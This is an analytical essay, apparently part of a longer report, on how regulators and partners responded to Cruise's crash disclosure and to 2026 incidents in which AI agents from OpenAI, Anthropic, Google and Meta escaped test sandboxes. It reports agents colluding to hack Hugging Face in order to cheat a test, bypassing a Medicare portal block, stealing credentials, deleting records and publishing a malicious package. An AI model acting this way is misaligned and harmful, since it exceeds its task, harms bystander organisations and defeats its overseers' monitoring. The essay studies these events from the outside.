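- The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, took $112,500. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first offered $75,000, and the CPUC asked it to explain why it should not pay more.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5m penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also required quarterly meetings and regular data on Cruise's operations for at least two years.
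- The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and an agreement that let Cruise avoid prosecution if it met the terms for three years.

The fines totalled about $2.1m. Rivard (2024), in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*, puts total investment in Cruise since 2016 at more than $10bn. The fines were about 0.02% of that sum, so any serious harm to Cruise from the omission must have come through lost permits, time or partners.

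### What Honda, Uber and GM did

Honda had invested in Cruise and helped develop its purpose-built robotaxi. On 19 October 2023, seventeen days after the crash and five days before the suspension, Honda (2023) announced a preliminary agreement with GM and Cruise to start a driverless taxi service in Japan in early 2026. The collision was public by then, but most news coverage had not mentioned the dragging, and Honda's managers may have known only what had been reported.

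Honda was still a partner more than a year after the Cruise crash, when GM stopped funding the robotaxi work. Honda then said it would reassess the Japanese project, according to The Star's *GM abandons robotaxi operations derailed by accident* (2024), and Just Auto reported its withdrawal from the partnership. Honda's exit is poor evidence of reputational damage, because GM had already ended the programme that was supposed to provide the cars.

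Uber partnered with Cruise after the suspension, agreeing in August 2024 to offer Cruise cars on its app from 2025. It risked little, since Cruise would be one of several suppliers and Uber could wait for the cars to return.

For more than a year after the pause, GM executives kept saying that the robotaxis would come back (Mathews, 2024, *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*). GM's share of Cruise grew from about 79% in January 2024 to about 90% that December. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would no longer fund robotaxi development (GM, 2024). In the announcement, it cited the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market, but did not mention the crash. It expected to save more than $1bn a year. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told analysts that robotaxis were not the company's core business, The Star reported.

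GM had good reason not to mention the crash, so its silence is weak evidence that the crash played no part. The crash may also have contributed to the reasons GM did give. Cruise's driverless service was halted for over a year while Waymo kept operating, which left GM facing a more competitive market and a longer wait for profits.

Still, cost and slow progress could explain GM's decision even without the scandal. Ford had stopped backing its own self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, and by the end of 2024 Tesla was the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis, according to Mathews. The timing also suggests that GM wasn't trying to escape Cruise's bad reputation, since it stayed through the worst publicity and left after Cruise had replaced much of its leadership and settled all three reporting cases.

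In both cases, state agencies imposed the early restrictions, while the main commercial partners stayed or invested more money. The two women who were hit had no contracts with the companies, and their injuries became expensive for those companies only because regulators acted.

### The cost of the crash and the cost of concealing it

The sequence of events supports blaming the omission. In the three weeks after the public learned that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, Cruise kept its permits and signed the agreement with Honda. It lost the permits after the DMV concluded that it had withheld some of what happened. Quinn Emanuel, which called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, reported that a California Highway Patrol official said his side felt "punked" and that the governor's office told a Cruise consultant the DMV was furious about the video.

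However, during those three weeks, most people had heard about a crash that a hit-and-run driver caused and a robotaxi could not avoid. They then learned, at almost the same time, that the robotaxi had made things worse by dragging the victim and that Cruise had failed to say so. Comparing Cruise's position before and after 24 October therefore attributes harm from the dragging to the concealment. Late notice from an AI developer, such as OpenAI's to Australia in 2026, creates the same difficulty.

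The DMV's order gives two separate grounds for suspending Cruise's permits. Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and its cars were unsafe because they might respond dangerously when a person was underneath. The second ground would have applied even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning. To get its permits back, Cruise had to answer eight requests, and full disclosure at the start would have dealt with only some of them. Five concerned the cause of the accident and the safety of its cars and procedures, two concerned its failure to share complete data, and one asked for the material it had given NHTSA.

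Cruise was already in a weak position before October. KQED reported at the time of the suspension that public opposition to driverless cars was growing and that Cruise's robotaxis had been in several recent crashes. Some regulators may have had little patience left for a serious accident.

Arizona suspended Uber's tests within eight days of the crash without accusing it of hiding anything, so a company can evidently lose permission to operate over the accident alone. But the comparison with Cruise is rough, because Herzberg died, Uber's software was at an earlier stage, and a different state made the decision. The case therefore cannot show how long California would have suspended Cruise if the company had been candid.

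How much of Cruise's delay resulted from its omission depends mainly on how long California would have suspended its permits if it had been candid, which is unknown. Cruise's driverless service had been suspended for about thirteen and a half months when GM gave up on it. The omission accounts for about seven and a half months of that if a candid Cruise would have been suspended for six months anyway, but only about six weeks if the suspension would have lasted a year.

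The DMV's internal messages between 3 and 24 October would be better evidence, because they could show whether officials were considering a suspension on safety grounds before they decided that Cruise had misled them. The department received the full video on 13 October, so messages from the next few days would be especially useful. Records of similar accidents that companies reported fully and at once would show how long a suspension usually lasts when candour is not in question. Board papers from GM and Honda could show whether the two companies changed their forecasts for Cruise because of the missing permits, the behaviour of the cars or a loss of trust in its managers.

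GM's share price is unlikely to show which failure investors were reacting to. The suspension came on the same day as GM's third-quarter earnings (Fortune, 2024), so they were responding to two pieces of news at once. Even without the earnings news, a fall in the price would have combined their reactions to the dragging and to the omission.

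## OpenAI after its agents entered Hugging Face and an Australian government portal

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health statistics portal. California could halt Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending the company's permits, but AI developers needed no comparable licence, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, complained in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The consequences for OpenAI therefore depended largely on what its partners did. Most partners whose decisions are public kept working with the company, and some asked for something in return.

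### The two intrusions

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it left off safeguards that it uses in its products and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped that environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers and took some private data.

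Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and on 16 July disclosed an attack by an "autonomous AI agent". OpenAI received its own alert on 19 July, linked it to the attack the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then studied the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that had escaped their isolation from one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the group cheat on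 the test. This gives a partner more reason to expect a repeat than if a single agent had malfunctioned.

The Australian breach came to light after the Hugging Face one, though it happened first. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got around a block on the Medicare statistics portal, which publishes aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate statistics and internal file names but no patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

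Marles also said that the agent's contact with three other official websites appeared "entirely normal". But the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) includes a failed attempt to get non-public medical data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government. On 23 November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and their dates show how long each part of the delay lasted.

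| Period in 2026 | Days | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI's security team had not yet documented the breach, or did so late in this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, but had not told Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had OpenAI's email, but the prime minister's office had not heard |
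| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office knew, but the public did not |

OpenAI therefore kept a known breach to itself for at least 29 of the 83 days before it sent the email. The earlier 54 days reflect poor monitoring more than secrecy, because OpenAI found the breach only by going back through billions of training and test runs. A partner should care about both the late discovery, which calls for better monitoring, and the late disclosure, which calls for a duty to report.

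OpenAI reported the breach by emailing an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, though it could presumably have contacted a minister or Australia's AI Safety Institute directly. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check. Once officials understood what had happened, some worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to, so the government was also concerned about its own reputation.

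With Cruise, it was hard to separate anger about the concealment from anger about the injuries. The Australian case is somewhat clearer because the measurable harm was small. Albanese objected to the breach itself because the agent had ignored repeated refusals, but the late notice probably damaged OpenAI's standing with the Australian government more than the loss of a few file names did.

### OpenAI's account of itself

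OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the July attack in a post with a headline about partnering with Hugging Face to address a security incident. It wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to its later timeline, the team did so three days after Hugging Face had told the public. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, called the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Executives at other AI companies pressed for details, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

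OpenAI was harder on itself in the reports it published on 26 August. An internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what the agents had been doing, and testing resumed. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response. *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, quotes a sentence from the technical report that uses "could have", a weaker admission. OpenAI came close to apologising in the blog post, writing that the incident should never have occurred.

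OpenAI itself disclosed that it had missed a warning, about five weeks after its first announcement, whereas Cruise's worst omission came out through regulators. Partners can reasonably count that in OpenAI's favour, but only a little, because sources had already told Reuters that the models behaved oddly during testing, and the outside investigators published on the same day as OpenAI.

OpenAI's explanation of what went wrong also helps in judging how likely a repeat is. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not used it in these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring for training and tests in which its most capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they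 can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Because the software already existed, OpenAI could at least fix the fault quickly.

A second failure soon weakened that reassurance. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was pausing some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents probing American government websites over the summer. Later in September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably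 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These pauses are better evidence of concern than a press release, because delaying a product costs money. They don't show whether OpenAI mainly feared another accident, regulators or losing customers. Outsiders also had to rely on OpenAI's account of which work had stopped.

The outside investigation gave partners only part of what they needed, because it did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site, took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that, except where noted, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. A customer deciding whether to renew would probably learn more from an independent test of the repairs than from more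 detail about the attack.

The list of affected organisations kept growing. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that OpenAI said on 25 September it had notified "dozens" of them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the work had gone more slowly than the company would like, and said staff were handling the most severe cases first.

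The same day, Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. WVIA's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reported that Transluce had found the traces on the open web. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI. OpenAI described most of the activity it had reviewed as routine research, and its disclosure covered access to public information at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Counting every notified organisation as a victim would therefore exaggerate the harm.

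### Hugging Face asks for computing power

Hugging Face, a victim of the attack, could have ended its working relationship with OpenAI. Instead, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and published two requests on 25 July. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026), he asked for "radical transparency", meaning the complete records of what the agents had done, and $100m worth of computing power so that the community of developers who use Hugging Face could build cyber defences.

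Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. In late July, Jacobs (2026) suggested in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* why the records might be the harder request to grant: they would expose how OpenAI's systems behave with weaker safeguards and could set a precedent for other companies. The August reports quoted many of the agents' messages but did not include the complete records that Delangue had asked for.

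OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the attack together. OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's own review and admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders greater access to its models for security work. Hugging Face had a practical use for that access. During the attack, commercial AI tools had blocked its requests to analyse the malicious code because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so it had used GLM 5.2, an openly available Chinese model, to go through more than 17,000 recorded actions. The concession was probably easy for OpenAI to make, and it gave Hugging Face a reason to use more of OpenAI's products.

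On 31 July Delangue told CNN that the attack was a crime, but that he was having "good conversations" with OpenAI, which had been a good partner before the intrusion. In *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) thought he was hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court.

In Tjemkes and Furrer's terms, Hugging Face chose voice over exit. That doesn't mean it trusted OpenAI as much as before, because it had other reasons to cooperate. A platform that hosts other companies' models gains little by excluding one of the most prominent developers, and a joint investigation was the quickest way to find out what the agents had taken. Delangue could also benefit from the publicity. In a statement for OpenAI's announcement, he thanked the company and argued that no single firm "working in secret" would solve AI safety, which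 is also an argument for using an open platform like his.

In September Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers depend on, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93bn. It promised to preserve users' choice of models and cloud services and not to require Nvidia hardware, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). Delangue said Hugging Face was selling because open-source AI needed more computing power, support and visibility. The attack evidently didn't stop Hugging Face from finding a buyer. But without a price agreed before July to compare with the $12.93bn, it's impossible to tell whether the attack lowered the company's value or the attention it drew raised it.

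The sale had still not closed in November. In *With Jensen Huang Gone, Hugging Face’s CEO Is Doubling Down*, Lee expected it to close in the first half of 2027 and wrote that the US Department of Justice had reportedly begun asking about its effect on competition. Lee also reported that Jensen Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive, which would make his promises about Hugging Face less certain. If the sale goes through, any remaining claim against OpenAI will belong to a subsidiary of Nvidia, a much larger company that also sells to AI developers. Nvidia could afford a legal fight more easily than Hugging Face, but it would have more business to lose by starting one.

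### An evaluator asks for more access

METR also kept working with OpenAI while asking for better terms. In late July, before its researchers had finished their inquiry, METR called on AI companies to log serious misconduct by agents and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst cases. It wanted the independent researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported.

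If METR had left, OpenAI would have lost a source of credibility, but METR would have given up the access it already had. An evaluator's strongest threat is to say publicly that a company withheld something important. Wijk and colleagues had a limited right to do this, since OpenAI agreed from the start that they could describe the terms of their work, and their report opened with a statement on redactions.

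### Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon

Several of OpenAI's largest commercial partners responded publicly to the attack, mostly by discussing government policy. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and others published a letter urging the American government not to ban open AI models, which anyone can download and run. Three days later Nvidia and dozens of other companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Perrigo interprets these moves as an attempt to stop the government from cracking down on open models in response to the attack.

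The companies were worried about spillover, a change in one organisation's reputation caused by another's conduct. OpenAI's agents had run on closed models, but the attack drew attention to what open models might soon be able to do. OpenAI later signed the letter too, so the other signatories were evidently not using it to distance themselves from OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic joined the alliance, so OpenAI's absence is poor evidence that the members had shunned it.

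The commercial relationships also continued. In September, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, and said that cloud services including Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock would offer it. Microsoft received $10bn from OpenAI in a quarter that fell mostly after the attack. Much of that money presumably came from commitments the two companies had made long before, so Microsoft would have received it whatever its managers thought of OpenAI's safety work. A better test would be whether Microsoft asked for new safeguards or different liability terms when it agreed to sell Astra, but such contracts are usually private.

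### Business customers

OpenAI's customers had less reason to worry about their own safety than the news coverage suggested. The company wrote that the July events did not affect customer data or how its products worked. It also retested the models with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, and found that their tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI was assessing its own products, but if its findings are roughly right, the attack should have only slightly changed an ordinary customer's estimate of p in the decision rule. A customer that lets agents act on the open internet faces a greater risk, because an agent could break into a stranger's system in that customer's name.

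Switching to another developer offered limited protection. In May, METR had published an assessment of internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that included 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. After OpenAI's announcement, several rivals disclosed intrusions by their own models, some of which occurred during tests by Irregular, which supplies several laboratories.

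News of a safety failure can lower people's opinion of a developer's care while raising their opinion of its product. OpenAI described the attack as a display of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", which might have appealed to some customers, such as a company looking for a model to test its own defences.

Individual customers' decisions are hard to trace because few businesses announce that they have renewed a software contract or shifted some of their work to another supplier. In August, OpenAI moved to cut off one prominent customer, the coding company Cursor, but it was responding to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, not to a safety failure. The main public evidence about customers as a whole is OpenAI's revenue.

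### Why revenue growth does not settle the matter

The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40bn, and Axios put it near $70bn on 29 September. These reports imply growth of about 75% in less than seven weeks, which is hard to reconcile with customers leaving in large numbers.

Both figures are uncertain. Annualised revenue usually means a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so one unusually good month can raise it by billions. Axios relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Axios also described its number as annual recurring revenue, which normally leaves out one-off sales, while The Business Times used the broader term "run rate", so the two figures may measure different things. "Over $40bn" and "near $70bn" are also approximate, and each could be off by a few billion dollars. The August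 figure may have described sales in July or earlier.

Even if both numbers are exact, they could easily hide the loss of customers who no longer trusted OpenAI. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between the two reports, which gave customers who wanted a stronger model a new reason to spend.

The cost of a damaged reputation is the difference between what OpenAI earned and what it would have earned without the incidents. The reported 75% growth in sales doesn't measure that difference. Suppose, for illustration, that annualised revenue would have reached $75bn if the agents had stayed in their test environment. With actual revenue at $70bn, the incidents would be costing OpenAI $5bn a year. If revenue would have been $70bn anyway, they would have cost it nothing in sales so far.

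Some losses would also appear late. A customer with an annual contract signed in March 2026 could not easily leave until March 2027, and a bank that had just begun considering OpenAI might take months to choose another developer. Other losses, such as the cost of more security reviews before each sale or of accepting more liability in a contract, might never appear in revenue.

Renewal rates would be better evidence, especially if customers whose contracts expired just before 21 July were compared with those whose contracts expired just after. OpenAI's share of spending among companies that buy from several developers would also help, because market growth would not affect it. If cautious customers such as hospitals and banks moved work away while others did not, that would suggest the incidents mattered more than the general quality of the models.

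Investors' behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. On 29 September Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn at a valuation of about $1.4tn, compared with $852bn in March, according to Reuters. This was an asking price, not a completed sale, and it followed six months of rapid growth and a major new model. An investor could think the attack had made OpenAI riskier and still pay 64% more for its shares than in March if expected profits had risen enough to compensate. The valuation does suggest that OpenAI's managers expected to find buyers without going below the March price.

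### The Australian government

Australia's national government was a victim of the Medicare breach and could also make laws. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese told Altman of his "extreme concern" and said he was deeply disappointed by the late notice. The government was already in disputes with large American technology companies over its social media ban for children under 16 and other new rules, so a firm public response also fitted its existing policy.

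Albanese announced a task force to urgently review how the government handles cyber incidents involving AI. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, helped with a forensic investigation of the breach and of whether the agent had affected other systems. The investigation was also to examine why the government had failed to notice the intrusion itself.

Several of the practical measures addressed the government's own weaknesses. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, asked for the portal's data to be moved from its outdated website to a better-protected one. Departments were also to retire other vulnerable systems faster, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). These measures reduce the harm from the next rogue agent, whoever built it, without penalizing OpenAI.

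None of these measures was a decision about whether to buy from OpenAI. Excluding the company from government contracts would have been the clearest sign that reputation had affected Australia's choice of partner. It is unclear whether any Australian agency limited its use of OpenAI's products after the breach, or whether the company's planned investments in the country changed. Albanese's anger does not show that either happened, because a department can keep using a supplier's software after a minister criticises the supplier.

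The breach may have more effect through legislation. By December the government was planning a dedicated AI safety law for 2027, and Information Age reported that the affair had strengthened the case for one. The law would presumably apply to every major developer, including those whose agents had never accessed an Australian website, so OpenAI would bear only part of the consequences of its failure. That weakens each company's incentive to be careful, although a legal duty to report breaches quickly could have eliminated most of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the breach but the government did not.

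### Lawmakers and courts in the United States

American authorities also began to act, though more slowly than California had against Cruise. In early September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, argued that companies should have to report such incidents, because under a voluntary system he could not tell whether the attack was the first of its kind. He already co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act and asked to co-sponsor another bill, which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

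The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the attack can at most have made it more urgent.

OpenAI also faced a lawsuit over the attack. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents do, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A court order to stop the hacking would restrict OpenAI even if all its customers and investors remained content.

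A criminal case would be harder to bring. Hutchins told Straight Arrow that the law on hacking by AI is unclear, because the offence requires a person to knowingly break into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors could charge Cruise over a false report its employees had written, but in OpenAI's case they would have to establish what staff knew while the agents were running. The obvious evidence to examine first would be the unauthorised internet access that one team noticed in late May.

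## Mercor and Irregular, two suppliers to the same laboratories

After the accidents at Uber, Cruise and OpenAI, other organisations had to decide whether to keep working with the developer involved. AI developers face the same decision about their own suppliers. In 2026, hackers broke into Mercor, which supplies training data. The same year, faulty tests by Irregular, which measures how well AI models can hack, let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attack real organisations.

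Meta suspended its work with Mercor, while OpenAI publicly kept working with Irregular. This is only thin evidence that developers treat suppliers more harshly for endangering the developers' secrets than for endangering third parties, because OpenAI and Anthropic apparently kept working with Mercor too, and it is unclear what Meta did about Irregular.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor is a San Francisco start-up that hires doctors, lawyers, scientists and other specialists as contractors to help train AI models, partly by judging the models' answers. A competitor could therefore learn from Mercor's files what a laboratory is trying to teach its next model.

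In March 2026, attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free tool that millions of developers use to connect their software to AI services. A Mercor spokesperson told reporters that the company was "one of the thousands of companies" affected. Lapsus$, a group known for extortion, separately claimed responsibility and posted samples of what it said was Mercor's data. According to Mint, the samples referred to workplace messages and support tickets, and included two videos that seemed to show contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not comment on whether the intruders had accessed or misused customer or contractor data.

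If the samples are genuine, Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's internal material. The samples don't show that the group had any laboratory's training methods, but a client deciding whether to keep sending Mercor work had to consider that possibility.

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, Mint reported, citing Wired's unnamed sources. Other major laboratories were reassessing their contracts. Social Media Today suggested that Meta wanted to distance itself from Mercor to avoid the bad publicity. Meta would have had reason to stop sending data to a compromised supplier even if the breach had never become public, so the pause alone doesn't show whether publicity influenced the decision.

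### Mercor's business after the breach

Mercor's sales were still rising three months after the attack. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese article published in July, summarised The Information's report on one of the company's financial documents. Mercor had taken in $614m in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still among its main customers. June's revenue was running at $2bn a year, or about $167m a month, compared with an average of $102m a month over the half-year.

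Meta had not lifted its pause by 22 July. The headline on *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) went further and said that Mercor had lost Meta as a client because of the breach. A pause of about four months costs a supplier paid by the month nearly as much as a cancellation, though the client can still come back. It is unclear whether Meta had returned by December.

The other laboratories evidently didn't leave Mercor en masse after their reviews. But Mercor's total revenue doesn't show what each laboratory concluded. One may have cut its spending while others increased theirs, and another may have stopped giving Mercor its most sensitive projects.

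On 10 November Mercor announced that it had raised $750m at a valuation of $20bn, twice its valuation of October 2025 (CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). Nvidia, which sells chips to Mercor's largest customers, was among the investors. Brendan Foody, who runs Mercor, put its gross annualised revenue at $3bn and said its number of customers had more than doubled in a year, to over 100 (NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*). The $3bn is one month's sales of $250m multiplied by twelve, and Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors.

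Investors were willing to pay twice the old price for Mercor even though they knew about its security failure. As with OpenAI's revenue, this doesn't rule out a loss from the breach, since Mercor might have grown faster with Meta as an active customer. According to one report, investors were also worried about how few customers Mercor depended on, and the attack had added to concerns about its stability. Mercor forecast that by 2028 start-ups and large companies outside the AI laboratories would bring in more revenue than the laboratories. If that happens, a single client's pause will hurt it less.

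The founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, two of Mercor's competitors, have also criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients, Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. A laboratory that believed the accusation should take it more seriously than the breach, because Mercor would have chosen to sell the kind of data that hackers stole. However, the accusers would gain customers if Mercor lost them.

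OpenAI went further than Meta when it stopped using Mixpanel, an analytics firm whose software tracks how people use websites and apps, after a breach at the firm in November 2025. Many companies sell similar software, and a developer can remove an analytics tool without disturbing the training of its models. Because switching was so easy, even a mild worry about another breach would have been enough reason to do it. The decision is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI thought worse of Mixpanel than Meta did of Mercor.

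### How Irregular's tests reached real companies

Irregular is based in Tel Aviv and had roughly 45 employees in August 2026, according to The Indian Express. Before releasing a model, AI developers hire Irregular to find out how dangerous the model could be if hackers used it. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulated attacks or more. Developers remove some of the models' usual safeguards for this work, as OpenAI did for its own tests.

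Many of these simulations are capture-the-flag exercises. The tester describes a fictional situation to the model, hides secret information (the "flag") on another machine and leaves the model to break in and find it. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but in some of Irregular's tests they did have it because somebody had misconfigured the test machines.

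One scenario asked whether a model could help a malicious employee steal from a medium-sized company's database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name without noticing that it matched a real web address. Most models stayed inside the simulation, but a few attacked the real site. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, a tester that ran 10,000 simulations would have about a 63% chance of at least one real attack. A laboratory that orders tests for every new model therefore can't treat the risk as negligible.

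Anthropic published the most detailed account. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in six runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
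- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a booby-trapped package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. In about an hour the package ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

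In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found some that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task. That brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

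The victims were bystanders, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion, so they could not have complained about it earlier. But Irregular found no evidence that anyone had breached customers' systems or leaked their data.

### Four disclosures in seven weeks

OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its agents had entered Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and told Irregular, a supplier to both laboratories, on 27 July. On 29 July Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in a separate, similar incident.

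The table gives the order in which the public found out, and what each developer has said about keeping Irregular.

| Developer | Disclosure in 2026 | What its models did in Irregular's tests | Position on Irregular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July, with a fourth incident in September | Broke into several organisations in four incidents | Expected more joint work in July, but did not name the testers it later resumed with |
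| OpenAI | 4 August | Broke into a real website that shared the fictional target's name | Continuing the partnership |
| Meta | By 7 August | Exploited a security flaw in another company's service | Unclear |
| Google | 18 September | Broke into three companies' systems in May | Unclear |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the issue six days after Irregular contacted it. Irregular has since indicated that it told Google in late July, along with the other developers (Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). If so, Google took about seven weeks to disclose it. Google may have needed time to check what had happened and warn the three companies, but OpenAI published while Irregular's audit was still under way.

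The delay may have helped Google. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, when people were asking whether anyone could control these models. Security experts who spoke to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson called the two companies' safeguards "sloppy" and their conduct negligent. By the time Google confirmed its part, the public knew that a single testing firm was behind the other laboratories' cases. Constantin pointed out that one badly configured test raises questions about how companies manage a supplier, rather than about the models, as four laboratories losing control of four models would. Google could benefit from this more reassuring interpretation after avoiding the early criticism. No one has measured how much the criticism hurt Anthropic, but a laboratory watching this sequence would not conclude that disclosing first is an advantage.

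### One issue or several

Irregular maintains that all the disclosures concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario. That fits OpenAI's incident and Claude Opus 4.7's, in which the model attacked a site that shared its name with the fictional target. It doesn't fit the rest of Anthropic's account, because each of the three incidents in the July post had a different fictional scenario, and neither the PyPI upload nor the scan of 9,000 targets depended on a shared name. The incidents did have a broader cause in common, an internet connection that should not have been there.

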